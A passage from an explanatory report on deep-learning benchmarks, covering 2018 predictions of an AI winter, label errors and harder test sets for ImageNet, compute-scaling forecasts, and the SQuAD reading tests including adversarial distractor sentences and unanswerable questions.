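Piekniewski gave more weight to self-driving cars than to ImageNet, calling them "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning's reputation. Test cars from the chip company Nvidia could not go ten miles without a person taking over, according to reports filed in California. Tesla had promised a drive across the United States without human help but had not made it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software spent several seconds trying to classify what was in front of it.

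Marcus had also mentioned disappointing products. Facebook had scaled back M, its digital assistant, and chatbots in general had not lived up to expectations. He warned that if driverless cars disappointed too, the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding.

In Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that interventions by safety drivers would have to fall by more than 60% a year for self-driving cars to be safe enough by the early 2020s. The actual reduction was about 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. At 60% a year, interventions would fall to about 6% of their original number in three years, while at 20% a year this would take about 12 years.

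The cars still had plenty of room to improve, so this evidence did not depend on a saturated test. But safe driving demands much more than high average accuracy. A photo program that is right 97% of the time is useful, while a car has to handle rare situations almost without fail, so image recognition could keep improving for years before anyone built a safe car. A missed deadline may also reflect an unrealistic promise as much as slow research.

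Readers of Piekniewski's post objected that AI was now making money and that he had left out Waymo, the leading self-driving company. In *AI winter addendum* (2018), Piekniewski replied that the main applications, such as image search and speech recognition, were almost three years old. He said Waymo's cars without safety drivers ran only in a quiet area with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour. He also argued that current profits mattered less than whether returns would meet investors' expectations.

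Some of Piekniewski's other evidence was weak. He cited a fall in tweets by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, as a sign of fading enthusiasm. Ng tweeted 0.80 times a day in 2016, 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in early 2018, but he had tweeted only 0.32 times a day in 2015, just before his busiest year. In October 2018 Piekniewski also wrote that AI had still not mastered the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but three days later he added that OpenAI had solved it.

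### How much rested on saturated scores

The table sorts the evidence behind the four claims.

| | Flattening scores | Brittleness and need for data | Slow products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somers | None | Main evidence, along with the age of backpropagation | None beyond a remark on the limits of self-driving cars |
| Chollet | Possibly implied, but no figures | Theoretical argument in his essays | None |
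| Marcus | Only Chollet's sentence | Main evidence | Assistants and chatbots, with a warning about cars |
| Piekniewski | Central to the argument about computing power | Supporting evidence | Main evidence |

Most of the pessimistic arguments did not depend on saturated scores. Only Piekniewski's argument about computing power clearly did, and even he considered self-driving cars more important. The lack of room for improvement on ImageNet therefore undermines only that argument. It does not explain why a network classified a turtle as a rifle, or why cars still needed safety drivers.

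### What later evidence could confirm or refute

Somers's suggestion would gain support if networks trained by backpropagation stopped improving on tests where their scores were still well below the maximum, especially if another learning method then overtook them. It would fail if the next major advances still came from backpropagation.

Chollet's claim covered vision and speech, so a breakthrough in reading or writing would not refute it. The relevant evidence is whether gains on harder image and speech tests shrank after 2017, even as the number of researchers grew.

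Marcus proposed his own tests, including answering open-ended questions about any video, passing a school science exam, transferring skills from one game to another, and building furniture with a robot from written instructions. He thought no single test would be enough. If deep learning alone succeeded on many of them, that would count strongly against his claim that it might be approaching a wall. Lasting failure, or success only after researchers added explicit rules and symbols, would support him. He also gave simpler questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin, and said that as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

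Researchers could check Piekniewski's claim about scaling by training one design at many sizes, with more data as well as more computation, and measuring the results on a test where scores were still well below the maximum. If the largest versions were hardly better than the smaller ones, he would be right.

A collapse in funding would confirm the winter he predicted, but at first funding rose. *AI Winter Sets In* cites a study that put venture investment in AI start-ups at $9.3 billion in 2018, up by more than 70% in a year. One year of growth did not refute him, because he expected enthusiasm to outlast the progress behind it and gave no date beyond "perhaps sooner rather than later". Each further year of rising investment would still make his forecast less useful.

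## Harder image tests after 2017 and what they showed

After the contest ended, top-1 accuracy on the validation photographs became the usual ImageNet score. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested the best network of 2018 and found that it named 96% of the photographs correctly within five guesses but only 83% with one.

| Year | System | Top-1 accuracy | Training pictures beyond ImageNet's own |
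|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | None |
| 2018 | PNASNet | 82.9% | None |
| 2018 | ResNeXt | 85.4% | About 1 billion from Instagram |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 300 million from a Google collection |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | A Google collection and captioned pictures |

Between PNASNet and CoCa the error fell by nearly half, from 17.1% to 9.0%. Chollet had claimed diminishing returns on effort, and these gains did take far more data than the 1.28 million pictures in ImageNet's training set. The error levelled off after 2022. When Volkov and colleagues tested ten models in 2026, the best, EVA-02, scored 91.3%, an error of 8.7%.

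### How many of the mistakes were real

An error of 9% overstated the room for improvement, because much of it came from the official labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation photographs to find out how much of the error was due to labelling. They used the guesses of several networks as candidate labels and asked five paid workers whether each candidate was in the picture. A photograph could now have several correct labels, and a system scored a point if its first guess was one of them.

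| | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 84.8% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.0% |

The last row shows that the official labels are wrong on one photograph in ten by the new standard. Noisy Student was wrong slightly less often.

From AlexNet to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by about 22 points on both sets of labels. From NASNet-A to Noisy Student, it rose by 5.8 points on the original labels and only 3.0 on the new ones. Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern across all their models. Each extra point on the original labels was associated with 0.86 points on the new ones for the less accurate half of the models, and 0.51 points for the more accurate half.

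Some of the missing gain came from learning the labellers' habits. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A system that chose at random among the correct answers would match the official label on about 30% of these photographs, but Noisy Student matched it on 71%. It had evidently learned from the training pictures which correct answer was likely to be the official label, and that does not help with recognising objects.

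Comparing the late gains in percentage points makes them look a little worse than they were, because there was less error to remove on the new labels. Noisy Student made 33% fewer errors than NASNet-A on the original labels and 24% fewer on the new ones.

Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced more of the wrong labels on the mislabelled photographs than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. However, correcting the labels did not change how the networks ranked on the whole validation set.

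*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) took the closest look at the remaining mistakes. A Google network with 89.5% top-1 accuracy still made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation photographs for which experts had already listed the acceptable labels. Five of the researchers reviewed these mistakes, which sometimes took a good deal of research. In one case, the network had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though nothing else about the car suggested it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate.

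The reviewers decided that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the network was right, the answer was unclear, or the official label was bad. The other 378 were real mistakes, an error rate of about 2%. Under the original labels, the same network's error rate was 10 to 11%, so roughly four-fifths of its official errors were not errors by the reviewers' standard. That standard is more lenient because it gives credit for naming any listed object in the picture.

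The reviewers thought about 40% of the real mistakes, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would be obvious to a person who knew the classes. Most of the rest were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog.

Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 validation photographs that were exact copies of training photographs but had different official labels. A network that repeated the label it had learned in training would be marked wrong.

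Some of the late gains were real. The researchers collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong networks had made an obvious mistake. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the residual networks, got between 10 and 25 of them right, while CoCa got 42. On a separate set of 1,000 photographs, the best network in the study scored 98.6% by the lenient standard, compared with 97.4% for the best of the trained people in Shankar and colleagues' comparison. The person did slightly better than the network on objects (99.0% to 98.8%) but worse on animals and other living things (95.4% to 98.4%).

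Later work raised the estimate of bad labels again. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, gave them suggestions from AI models, and had them relabel the whole validation set. They judged about 12% of the official labels wrong, twice the share that Northcutt and colleagues had confirmed. The 12% includes the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

That leaves about 4,150 photographs with a wrong official label and at least one right answer. On these, EVA-02 gave a right answer about a third of the time. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model with much lower ImageNet scores overall, did so for about 44%. The comparison slightly favours GPT-5.4, because related models had supplied some of the annotators' suggestions. Even so, the result fits the other evidence that networks trained to match ImageNet's labels also learned its errors.

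### ImageNetV2: new photographs collected in the old way

Another suspicion was that some winning designs suited the test photographs by luck, because researchers had spent years trying many designs on the same 50,000 photographs and keeping the ones that scored best. If so, the late gains would shrink or vanish on new photographs.

Recht and colleagues tested this by building ImageNetV2, a new set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original recipe as closely as they could. They took candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and kept to pictures uploaded at around the same time. Paid workers then picked out the ones that showed a given class, following the original instructions. Here is how some well-known networks did:

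| Network | Original photographs | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every network did much worse on the new photographs. With five guesses per photograph, PNASNet's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which put it between the contest winners of 2013 and 2014. The random choice of photographs could account for only about one percentage point of that drop.

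However, the networks stayed in almost the same order, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.19), so each extra point of accuracy on the original photographs went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. From ResNet-152 to NASNet-A, for example, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on the original photographs and 5.2 on the new. If researchers had merely been fitting their designs to the original photographs, the more recent networks would have gained little on the new ones, and the slope would have been below 1.

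ImageNetV2 was harder, so scores on it had more room to rise, and a slope above 1 doesn't mean that progress was faster than it had seemed. NASNet-A made 19% fewer errors than ResNet-152 on the old photographs and 16% fewer on the new ones.

This result is compatible with Beyer and colleagues' finding that about half of the late gains disappeared when they relabelled the original photographs. Recht and colleagues used new photographs but kept the method of labelling, so a network that had learned the labellers' habits would benefit from them on ImageNetV2 too. The late gains carried over to new photographs of the same kind, but some of them came from predicting labels better.

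How much the drop of 10 to 13 points says about the networks is less clear. It depended heavily on which correctly labelled photographs the researchers chose. For each candidate they knew what share of the workers had picked it as an example of its class. They made three versions of the test:

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked each one | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
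|---|---|---|
| To match the original validation set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop in the matched version to an unintended statistical bias in how it was built. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports their estimate that the true drop was less than 3.6 points. ImageNetV2 is therefore better evidence that the gains were real than that the scores had been badly inflated. Still, people do about equally well on the two sets of photographs, so whatever made the new ones harder affected the networks more.

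### ObjectNet and ImageNet-A: much larger drops

Two other tests deliberately departed from ImageNet. Photographs posted online usually show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. A network can use such regularities to guess the object without recognising its shape. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to remove these regularities.

The researchers paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. An app chose the room, the camera angle and the object's position at random, and showed an animation of how to turn the object. One person might have to photograph a chair lying on its back in a bathroom. After checking the photographs, the researchers kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 kinds of object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. In some ways the pictures are easier than ImageNet's, since the object is usually in the centre with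 little in front of it.

On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better than older ones on both tests, but the gap between the tests remained large.

Other things in the picture caused part of the gap. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), a reanalysis of ObjectNet, cropped each photograph to the object. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points in one comparison and 20 to 30 in another. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. Even adding 25 points to the best published result would not have closed the gap, so unusual positions and angles must also have caused much of the difficulty.

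Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A harder still by selecting its photographs for difficulty. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, discarded every one that a standard network, ResNet-50, could identify, and picked clear examples by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures. The network failed on 8,925 of them, a further filter for variety left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80. The full test has 7,500 photographs.

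DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary networks score 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. Many of the networks' mistakes came from relying on the surroundings. They tended to predict a hummingbird when there was only a feeder, and a shovel when there was snow. In frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

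The test contains only photographs that a similar network had already got wrong, so a score of 2% is not an estimate of how often such networks fail in everyday use. It does show that different networks shared the same weaknesses. ObjectNet is better evidence that ImageNet scores had overstated what the networks could do, since nobody chose its pictures for being hard. A system could score above the human estimate on ImageNet and still fail to recognise a chair on its side.

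### Closing the gap

With these tests, researchers could check whether anything made networks less dependent on familiar photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is tested on, and "natural" here means the photographs were unaltered.

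A better network will usually do better on every test, so a higher ObjectNet score does not show that a new method has made a network more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore used ordinary networks to work out what score on the shifted test normally goes with a given ImageNet score. They called anything above that effective robustness:

effective robustness = actual score on the shifted test − score expected from the ImageNet score

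For example, a network that scores 80% on ImageNet should score about 68.6% on ImageNetV2, based on the ImageNetV2 line above. If it scores 70.6% instead, its effective robustness is 2 points.

Most of the special methods gave no extra robustness. Many made networks better at handling artificial damage, such as blur or digital noise, but this hardly helped with real photographs from a new source. Training on larger and more varied collections was the main exception, and its benefit was small. In the best case, Noisy Student's accuracy fell 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million Google pictures had no extra robustness.

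On ImageNet-A, by contrast, networks more accurate than ResNet-50 gained at least 8 points for each extra point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues concluded that photographs chosen to defeat one network are not necessarily hard for later ones.

OpenAI narrowed the gap much further with CLIP, which it described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from a very large collection of pictures paired with text, not from ImageNet's labels. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with the name of each class and chooses the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because the system has had no training examples for that test.

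The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about the same as ResNet-101, a network from 2015. It did far better than ResNet-101 on seven sets of photographs from other sources, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. CLIP models narrowed the gap between scores on ImageNet and scores on these sets by up to 75%.

OpenAI's researchers then fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's output, using ImageNet's training pictures. The ImageNet score rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain equal to about three years of progress in the record ImageNet score. Average accuracy on the seven other tests fell slightly. Accuracy dropped by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A, and rose clearly only on ImageNetV2.

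This experiment shows the limits of the reassuring slope that Recht and colleagues had found. A nine-point gain on ImageNet could carry over to ImageNetV2, which was built using ImageNet's methods, yet bring no improvement on other photographs. ImageNet scores could also hide progress. Someone following only those scores in 2021 would have seen a model tie the best score of 2018 and missed a large improvement.

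Later studies examined where CLIP's robustness came from. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP-style models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, which suggests that the variety of CLIP's original training data mattered more than its use of language. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) confirmed that zero-shot CLIP models were clearly the most robust, and found that some of the advantage survived further training on ImageNet. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) noted that some of CLIP's robustness might come from overlap between its training data and the test photographs. CLIP also remained vulnerable to images that had been artificially damaged or altered to fool it.

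Results from 2026 give a minimum for more recent models. To estimate how many labels were wrong in these tests, Volkov and colleagues counted the photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a later model of CLIP's type, gave the same answer, and how often that answer differed from the official label. The rest of those answers were right for both models, which sets a floor under each model's score:

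| Test | Photographs | Both models right | Lowest possible score for either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | about 6,040 | 60% |
| ObjectNet (shared classes) | 18,574 | about 10,850 | 58% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | about 3,020 | 40% |

SigLIP2-g's real scores must be well above these lower bounds, because the table leaves out every photograph that only one model got right, and SigLIP2-g is much better than the other model at ImageNet classes. Even the lower bounds are far above DenseNet-121's 2% on ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet, a drop of at least 40 points would have put the best network of 2018 at about 43% or lower.

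The same method suggests that at least 436 labels in ImageNetV2, 436 in ObjectNet's shared classes and 433 in ImageNet-A are wrong. These tests therefore have ceilings below 100% too, but wrong labels on 2 to 6% of the photographs cannot explain drops of 40 points or more.

### A forecast based on the cost of computation

As harder tests appeared, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) studied how long progress on the existing ones could continue. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, they collected 1,058 papers and, where the papers gave enough detail, compared each system's error with the computation used to train it. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable.

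For each benchmark they fitted a curve in which a fixed percentage cut in error always multiplies the computation by the same amount. If the error is to fall from e₁ to e₂, the computation must grow by a factor of

(e₁ / e₂)^α

The exponent α measures how steeply the computation needed rises as performance improves. Thompson and colleagues expected it to be at least 4 on theoretical grounds. They estimated from the data that it was about 14 for ImageNet, based on the hardware used, and about 50 for object detection on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

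| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target | Extra computation | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | 11.5% | 5% | 100,000 times | $100 billion |
| COCO, detection | 46.7% | 30% | 1 billion times | $1,000 trillion |

Reaching the COCO target would take 10³² arithmetic operations and cost roughly ten times what the world economy produces in a year. Thompson and colleagues presented these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend that much.

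The weakness of the ImageNet forecast is that it uses the official error, which includes the photographs with bad labels. Suppose that 6% of the labels are impossible to match, and that halving the avoidable error always takes 16 times as much computation, which corresponds to the theoretical exponent of 4. Someone who knows only the official error will then see this:

| Official error | Avoidable error | Extra computation | Exponent calculated from official error |
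|---|---|---|---|
| 18% to 12% | 12% to 6% | 16 times | 6.8 |
| 12% to 9% | 6% to 3% | 16 times | 9.6 |
| 9% to 7.5% | 3% to 1.5% | 16 times | 15.2 |

Real improvement takes the same amount of computation in every row, but the calculated exponent more than doubles. A high exponent can therefore mean that further progress requires much more computation, or just that scores are getting close to the ceiling. The same curve also gives a computation estimate for targets that no amount of computation could reach, such as an official error of 5% in this example.

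Something similar probably applies to the real 5% target. If 12% of the official labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues found, a system that made no other mistakes would still have to reproduce more than half of the wrong labels to reach 5%. The best error in their 2026 comparison was 8.7%. That is consistent with the forecast, but it is weak evidence about the cost of better image recognition. By the lenient standard of Vasudevan and colleagues, the error was already below 2% in 2022.

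The ImageNet curve was not obviously wrong when extrapolated over a shorter range. It implies that reducing the error rate from 11.5% to the 9.0% that CoCa reached in 2022 would take about 31 times more computation. Thompson and colleagues estimated that computation for leading systems had recently grown about tenfold a year, so an increase of that size would not have been unusual.

The COCO exponent of 50 is much harder to believe. Bad labels may account for some of it, since even Volkov's trained annotators differed over exactly where to draw boxes around objects. But if the true exponent were 4, more than nine-tenths of the error would have to be unavoidable to produce a figure of 50.

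The researchers' measure of computation is a likelier contributor. They multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, which they acknowledged was imprecise. Random errors in that estimate make the link between computation and accuracy look weaker than it is. The same improvement then seems to take more computation, which raises the exponent.

Earlier results on a similar task also count against such a steep rise in computation. In ImageNet's own detection contest, the winning score rose from 62% in 2015 to 73% in 2017, so the error, as Thompson and colleagues measure it, fell from 38% to 27%. With an exponent of 50, that would have taken about 26 million times more computation. OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs of any kind grew 300,000-fold over a period three times as long. The two detection tests use different pictures and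 scoring, so this doesn't give the right exponent for COCO, but it does show that better methods had recently cut detection errors with a tiny fraction of the computation that the curve implies.

CLIP offered a cleaner way to study how computation affects performance. OpenAI's researchers trained five models of one family at different sizes. Piekniewski had argued that larger networks had stopped helping, but without this kind of experiment. The researchers averaged the error over 36 datasets so that no single test's ceiling could dominate the result. The average error fell steadily as computation grew 44-fold, with no sign of levelling off, although progress on individual tests was much more uneven.

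## SQuAD from 2016 to 2019: reading tests matched and replaced

In June 2016, four Stanford computer scientists released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), hoping it would do for reading what ImageNet had done for object recognition. Within nineteen months, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba had passed the human baseline on one of its two scores, and newspapers reported that computers could read better than people. This time the common mistake was to think that AI had solved reading, rather than that its progress had stalled.

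### Marking the answer in a paragraph

Each SQuAD item pairs a Wikipedia paragraph with a question about it. The system answers by marking a span, an unbroken run of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity". If the question is what causes precipitation to fall, the system should mark "gravity". The system gets no list of options, and even a 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 possible spans, but the answer always appears word for word in the paragraph.

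Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD from 536 articles picked at random from the 10,000 most heavily linked in English Wikipedia. Paid workers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answers. A question that repeats the paragraph's wording is easy to match to the text, so the researchers encouraged workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the web page. The dataset contained 107,785 questions, with about 80% of the articles in the training set. Stanford kept the 9,533 test questions secret and ran other teams' systems on them itself.

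Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Suppose that the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system marks "monsoon trough". The exact match score is zero. For F1, both of the system's words are in the reference, so its precision is 2/2. The reference has four words without "the", and the system found two of them, so its recall is 2/4. F1 combines the two:

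F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, the system gets the score for the one its answer matches best. The published figure is the average over all questions.

### A human baseline that depends on the method

Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each development and test question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer to each question against the remaining ones. In the first version of the dataset, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. In most of the mismatches, people agreed on the answer but not on how many words to include. For version 1.1, which later systems used, Stanford's public leaderboard lists human scores of 82.3% and 91.2%.

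This method is harder on people than on systems. Suppose that three workers answer "monsoon trough", "movement of the monsoon trough" and "trough". A system that gives any of these answers gets an exact match. The second worker doesn't, because the scoring compares that worker's answer only with the other two. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that holding out one answer this way underestimates people relative to systems.

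The baseline also came from one hurried person per question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang acknowledged in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that this had probably understated human performance. For *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang had three workers answer each question in a sample and scored the majority answer, which gave an F1 of 92.6%. But the paper that introduced *NewsQA* (2016), a similar test, used a different method and reported a human F1 of only 80.7% on SQuAD.

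The choice of baseline changes the date on which computers overtook people by nearly two years:

| Human F1 | Source | First leaderboard entry above it |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7% | *NewsQA* | January 2017 |
| 91.2% | Official baseline | September 2018 |
| 92.6% | Jia and Liang's majority vote | October 2018 |

(The dates are rough, because the people did not all answer the same questions as the systems.)

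### The leaderboard from 2016 to BERT

Rajpurkar and colleagues published a simple baseline system with the dataset. It scored candidate phrases using features such as how many words the surrounding sentence shared with the question. Neural networks outperformed it within months.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Stanford's baseline (version 1.0) | 40.4% | 51.0% |
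| August 2016 | Match-LSTM, Singapore Management University | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks, Salesforce | 71.6% | 80.4% |
| 17 December 2017 | r-net, Microsoft | 82.14% | 88.13% |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+, Microsoft | 82.65% | 88.49% |
| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+, Alibaba | 82.44% | 88.61% |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet, Microsoft | 85.95% | 91.68% |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT, Google | 87.43% | 93.16% |
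| | Human baseline | 82.30% | 91.22% |

The January results were a small gain in a period of steady improvement. Microsoft's previous system had been 0.17 points below the human exact-match score in December, and its new one was 0.35 points above it. On 9,533 questions, that lead amounts to 33 answers, and Alibaba's to 13. Microsoft's system still missed about 1,650 questions. On F1, which gives partial credit for answers with a missing or extra word, both systems were more than two and a half points below the human score, which no system matched until September.

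BERT, which arrived nine days after that, was a bigger change. Earlier systems had mostly learned reading comprehension from SQuAD's own training questions. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a large network on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training software selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. This step, called pretraining, needs no human labels. To adapt the network to SQuAD, the researchers added only two sets of numbers, one to score each word as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. Adapting it could take as little as half an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. The same pretrained network set records on general language tests.

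BERT also provided a small test of Piekniewski's claim, made earlier that year, that larger networks brought little benefit. Devlin and colleagues trained one design in two sizes on the same text. The larger network, with about three times as many parameters, scored 90.9% on SQuAD's development questions, compared with 88.5% for the smaller one, and so had about a fifth less error.

### "Computer AI can now read better than you do"

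Both companies presented their January results as milestones. Microsoft called its score a "major milestone" and said its team had reached "human parity" on the exact-match portion. Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing welcomed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alizila, the company's own news site. Alibaba said this was the first time a machine had outdone a person in such a contest, although Microsoft's entry is dated two days earlier on the leaderboard.

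Headlines left out the remaining qualifications. Fortune ran a Bloomberg story under the title *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The story said the test had more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, including the training questions. CNN reported that "computers are getting better than humans at reading". Another headline was "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk".

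Corrections followed quickly. On 15 January, Gary Marcus warned on Twitter of "grossly misleading reports" and said the test showed only that machines could highlight relevant passages (post reproduced by The Next Web). Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking organisation, called the result "an academic milestone not a practical one". The Associated Press report *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O'Brien, 2018) included a caution that this was "a long way from computers being able to read" general text as people do.

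SQuAD's creators gave the most detailed correction in The Verge's *No, machines can't read better than humans*, which downes.ca reposted. Pranav Rajpurkar said many of the systems relied on pattern matching. Percy Liang gave the example of a question about when someone was born, where a system can pick out the word "when" and look for a date. He compared the systems to a student who gets good marks without knowing the subject. He said even primary-school reading exercises were harder, because they often include questions about why a character did something.

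Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that SQuAD's makers had measured human performance to check the quality of the data, not to find out how well people read. The workers earned a few cents per question and had a time limit, so "maybe they weren't really doing their best". But Rajpurkar defended the achievement, saying that before SQuAD nobody could have been certain that computers would ever match people even on factual questions about Wikipedia.

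### Adding one misleading sentence

There had been evidence for six months that the scores overstated the systems' reading ability. In July 2017, Jia and Liang ended each SQuAD paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. They made these sentences in four steps, which they illustrated with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

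1. Software changed key words in the question, replacing names with similar names and adjectives with their opposites. "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. It chose a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
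4. Five paid workers each corrected the grammar, and three others rejected any version that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the real answer.

This left up to five sentences for each question. Jia and Liang tried every sentence on each system and kept the one that produced that system's worst answer. On 1,000 development questions, the mean F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

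Keeping only the worst of several attempts exaggerates the weakness, because anyone's worst score is usually below their typical one. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, and much of that drop came from mistakes unrelated to the added sentence. In a second version of the experiment, which used one approved sentence chosen at random, human F1 fell by only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost about 29 points on average.

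The experiment also shows that progress on the ordinary test did not always make systems harder to mislead. IBM's Dynamic Chunk Reader, from September 2016, scored 69.3% on the original questions, and a version of BiDAF, from February 2017, scored 80.0%. With one random misleading sentence added, they scored 45.1% and 46.9%, so BiDAF's lead shrank from almost eleven points to less than two. Some later designs were harder to mislead. Mnemonic Reader scored slightly below BiDAF on the original questions but about eight points above it with the random sentence. Jia and Liang suggested that this was because its design could link distant parts of a paragraph.

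SQuAD did little to train systems to distinguish an answer from a sentence that merely resembles one. Since every question had an answer in its passage, choosing the most closely related span was usually enough. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang later noted that systems trained on misleading sentences were no longer easily fooled by similar ones. A harder test therefore had to stay hard even for systems trained on it.

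### Questions with no answer

SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, was designed to test whether systems could recognize when a paragraph didn't answer a question. It combined the old questions with 53,775 new ones that their paragraphs could not answer. Paid workers wrote the new questions after seeing the existing ones, and each paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph says that several wildlife laws met with little opposition, and the new question asks which laws faced significant opposition. A system that looks for a phrase near the word "opposition" will select "later laws", but the correct response is to give no answer.

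One strong system had an F1 of 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1, but the same design scored 66.3% when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. Nearly half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions were unanswerable, so a program that never answered would have scored 48.9%. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also improved the human baseline by collecting an average of 4.8 answers per question and taking the majority answer, which gave an F1 of 89.5%. The gap between this design and people grew from 5.4 points on SQuAD 1.1 to 23.2 on SQuAD 2.0.

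Systems closed the gap with people in less than ten months. The first baselines on the leaderboard are dated 30 May 2018. By September the record was 77.1%. BERT reached 83.1% in November, after a simple change that let it choose "no answer" unless the best span scored sufficiently higher. On 20 March 2019, a system built on BERT by a laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK narrowly passed people on both scores, with 87.1% on exact match and 89.5% on F1. By September 2019, Google's ALBERT was nearly three points above the human F1.

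This quick recovery limits what one can conclude from the original drop. In 2018, systems with high SQuAD scores could not tell when a paragraph lacked an answer, which is a basic part of reading. But the same general methods could learn this skill once researchers tested for it and provided training examples.

### Arithmetic over text

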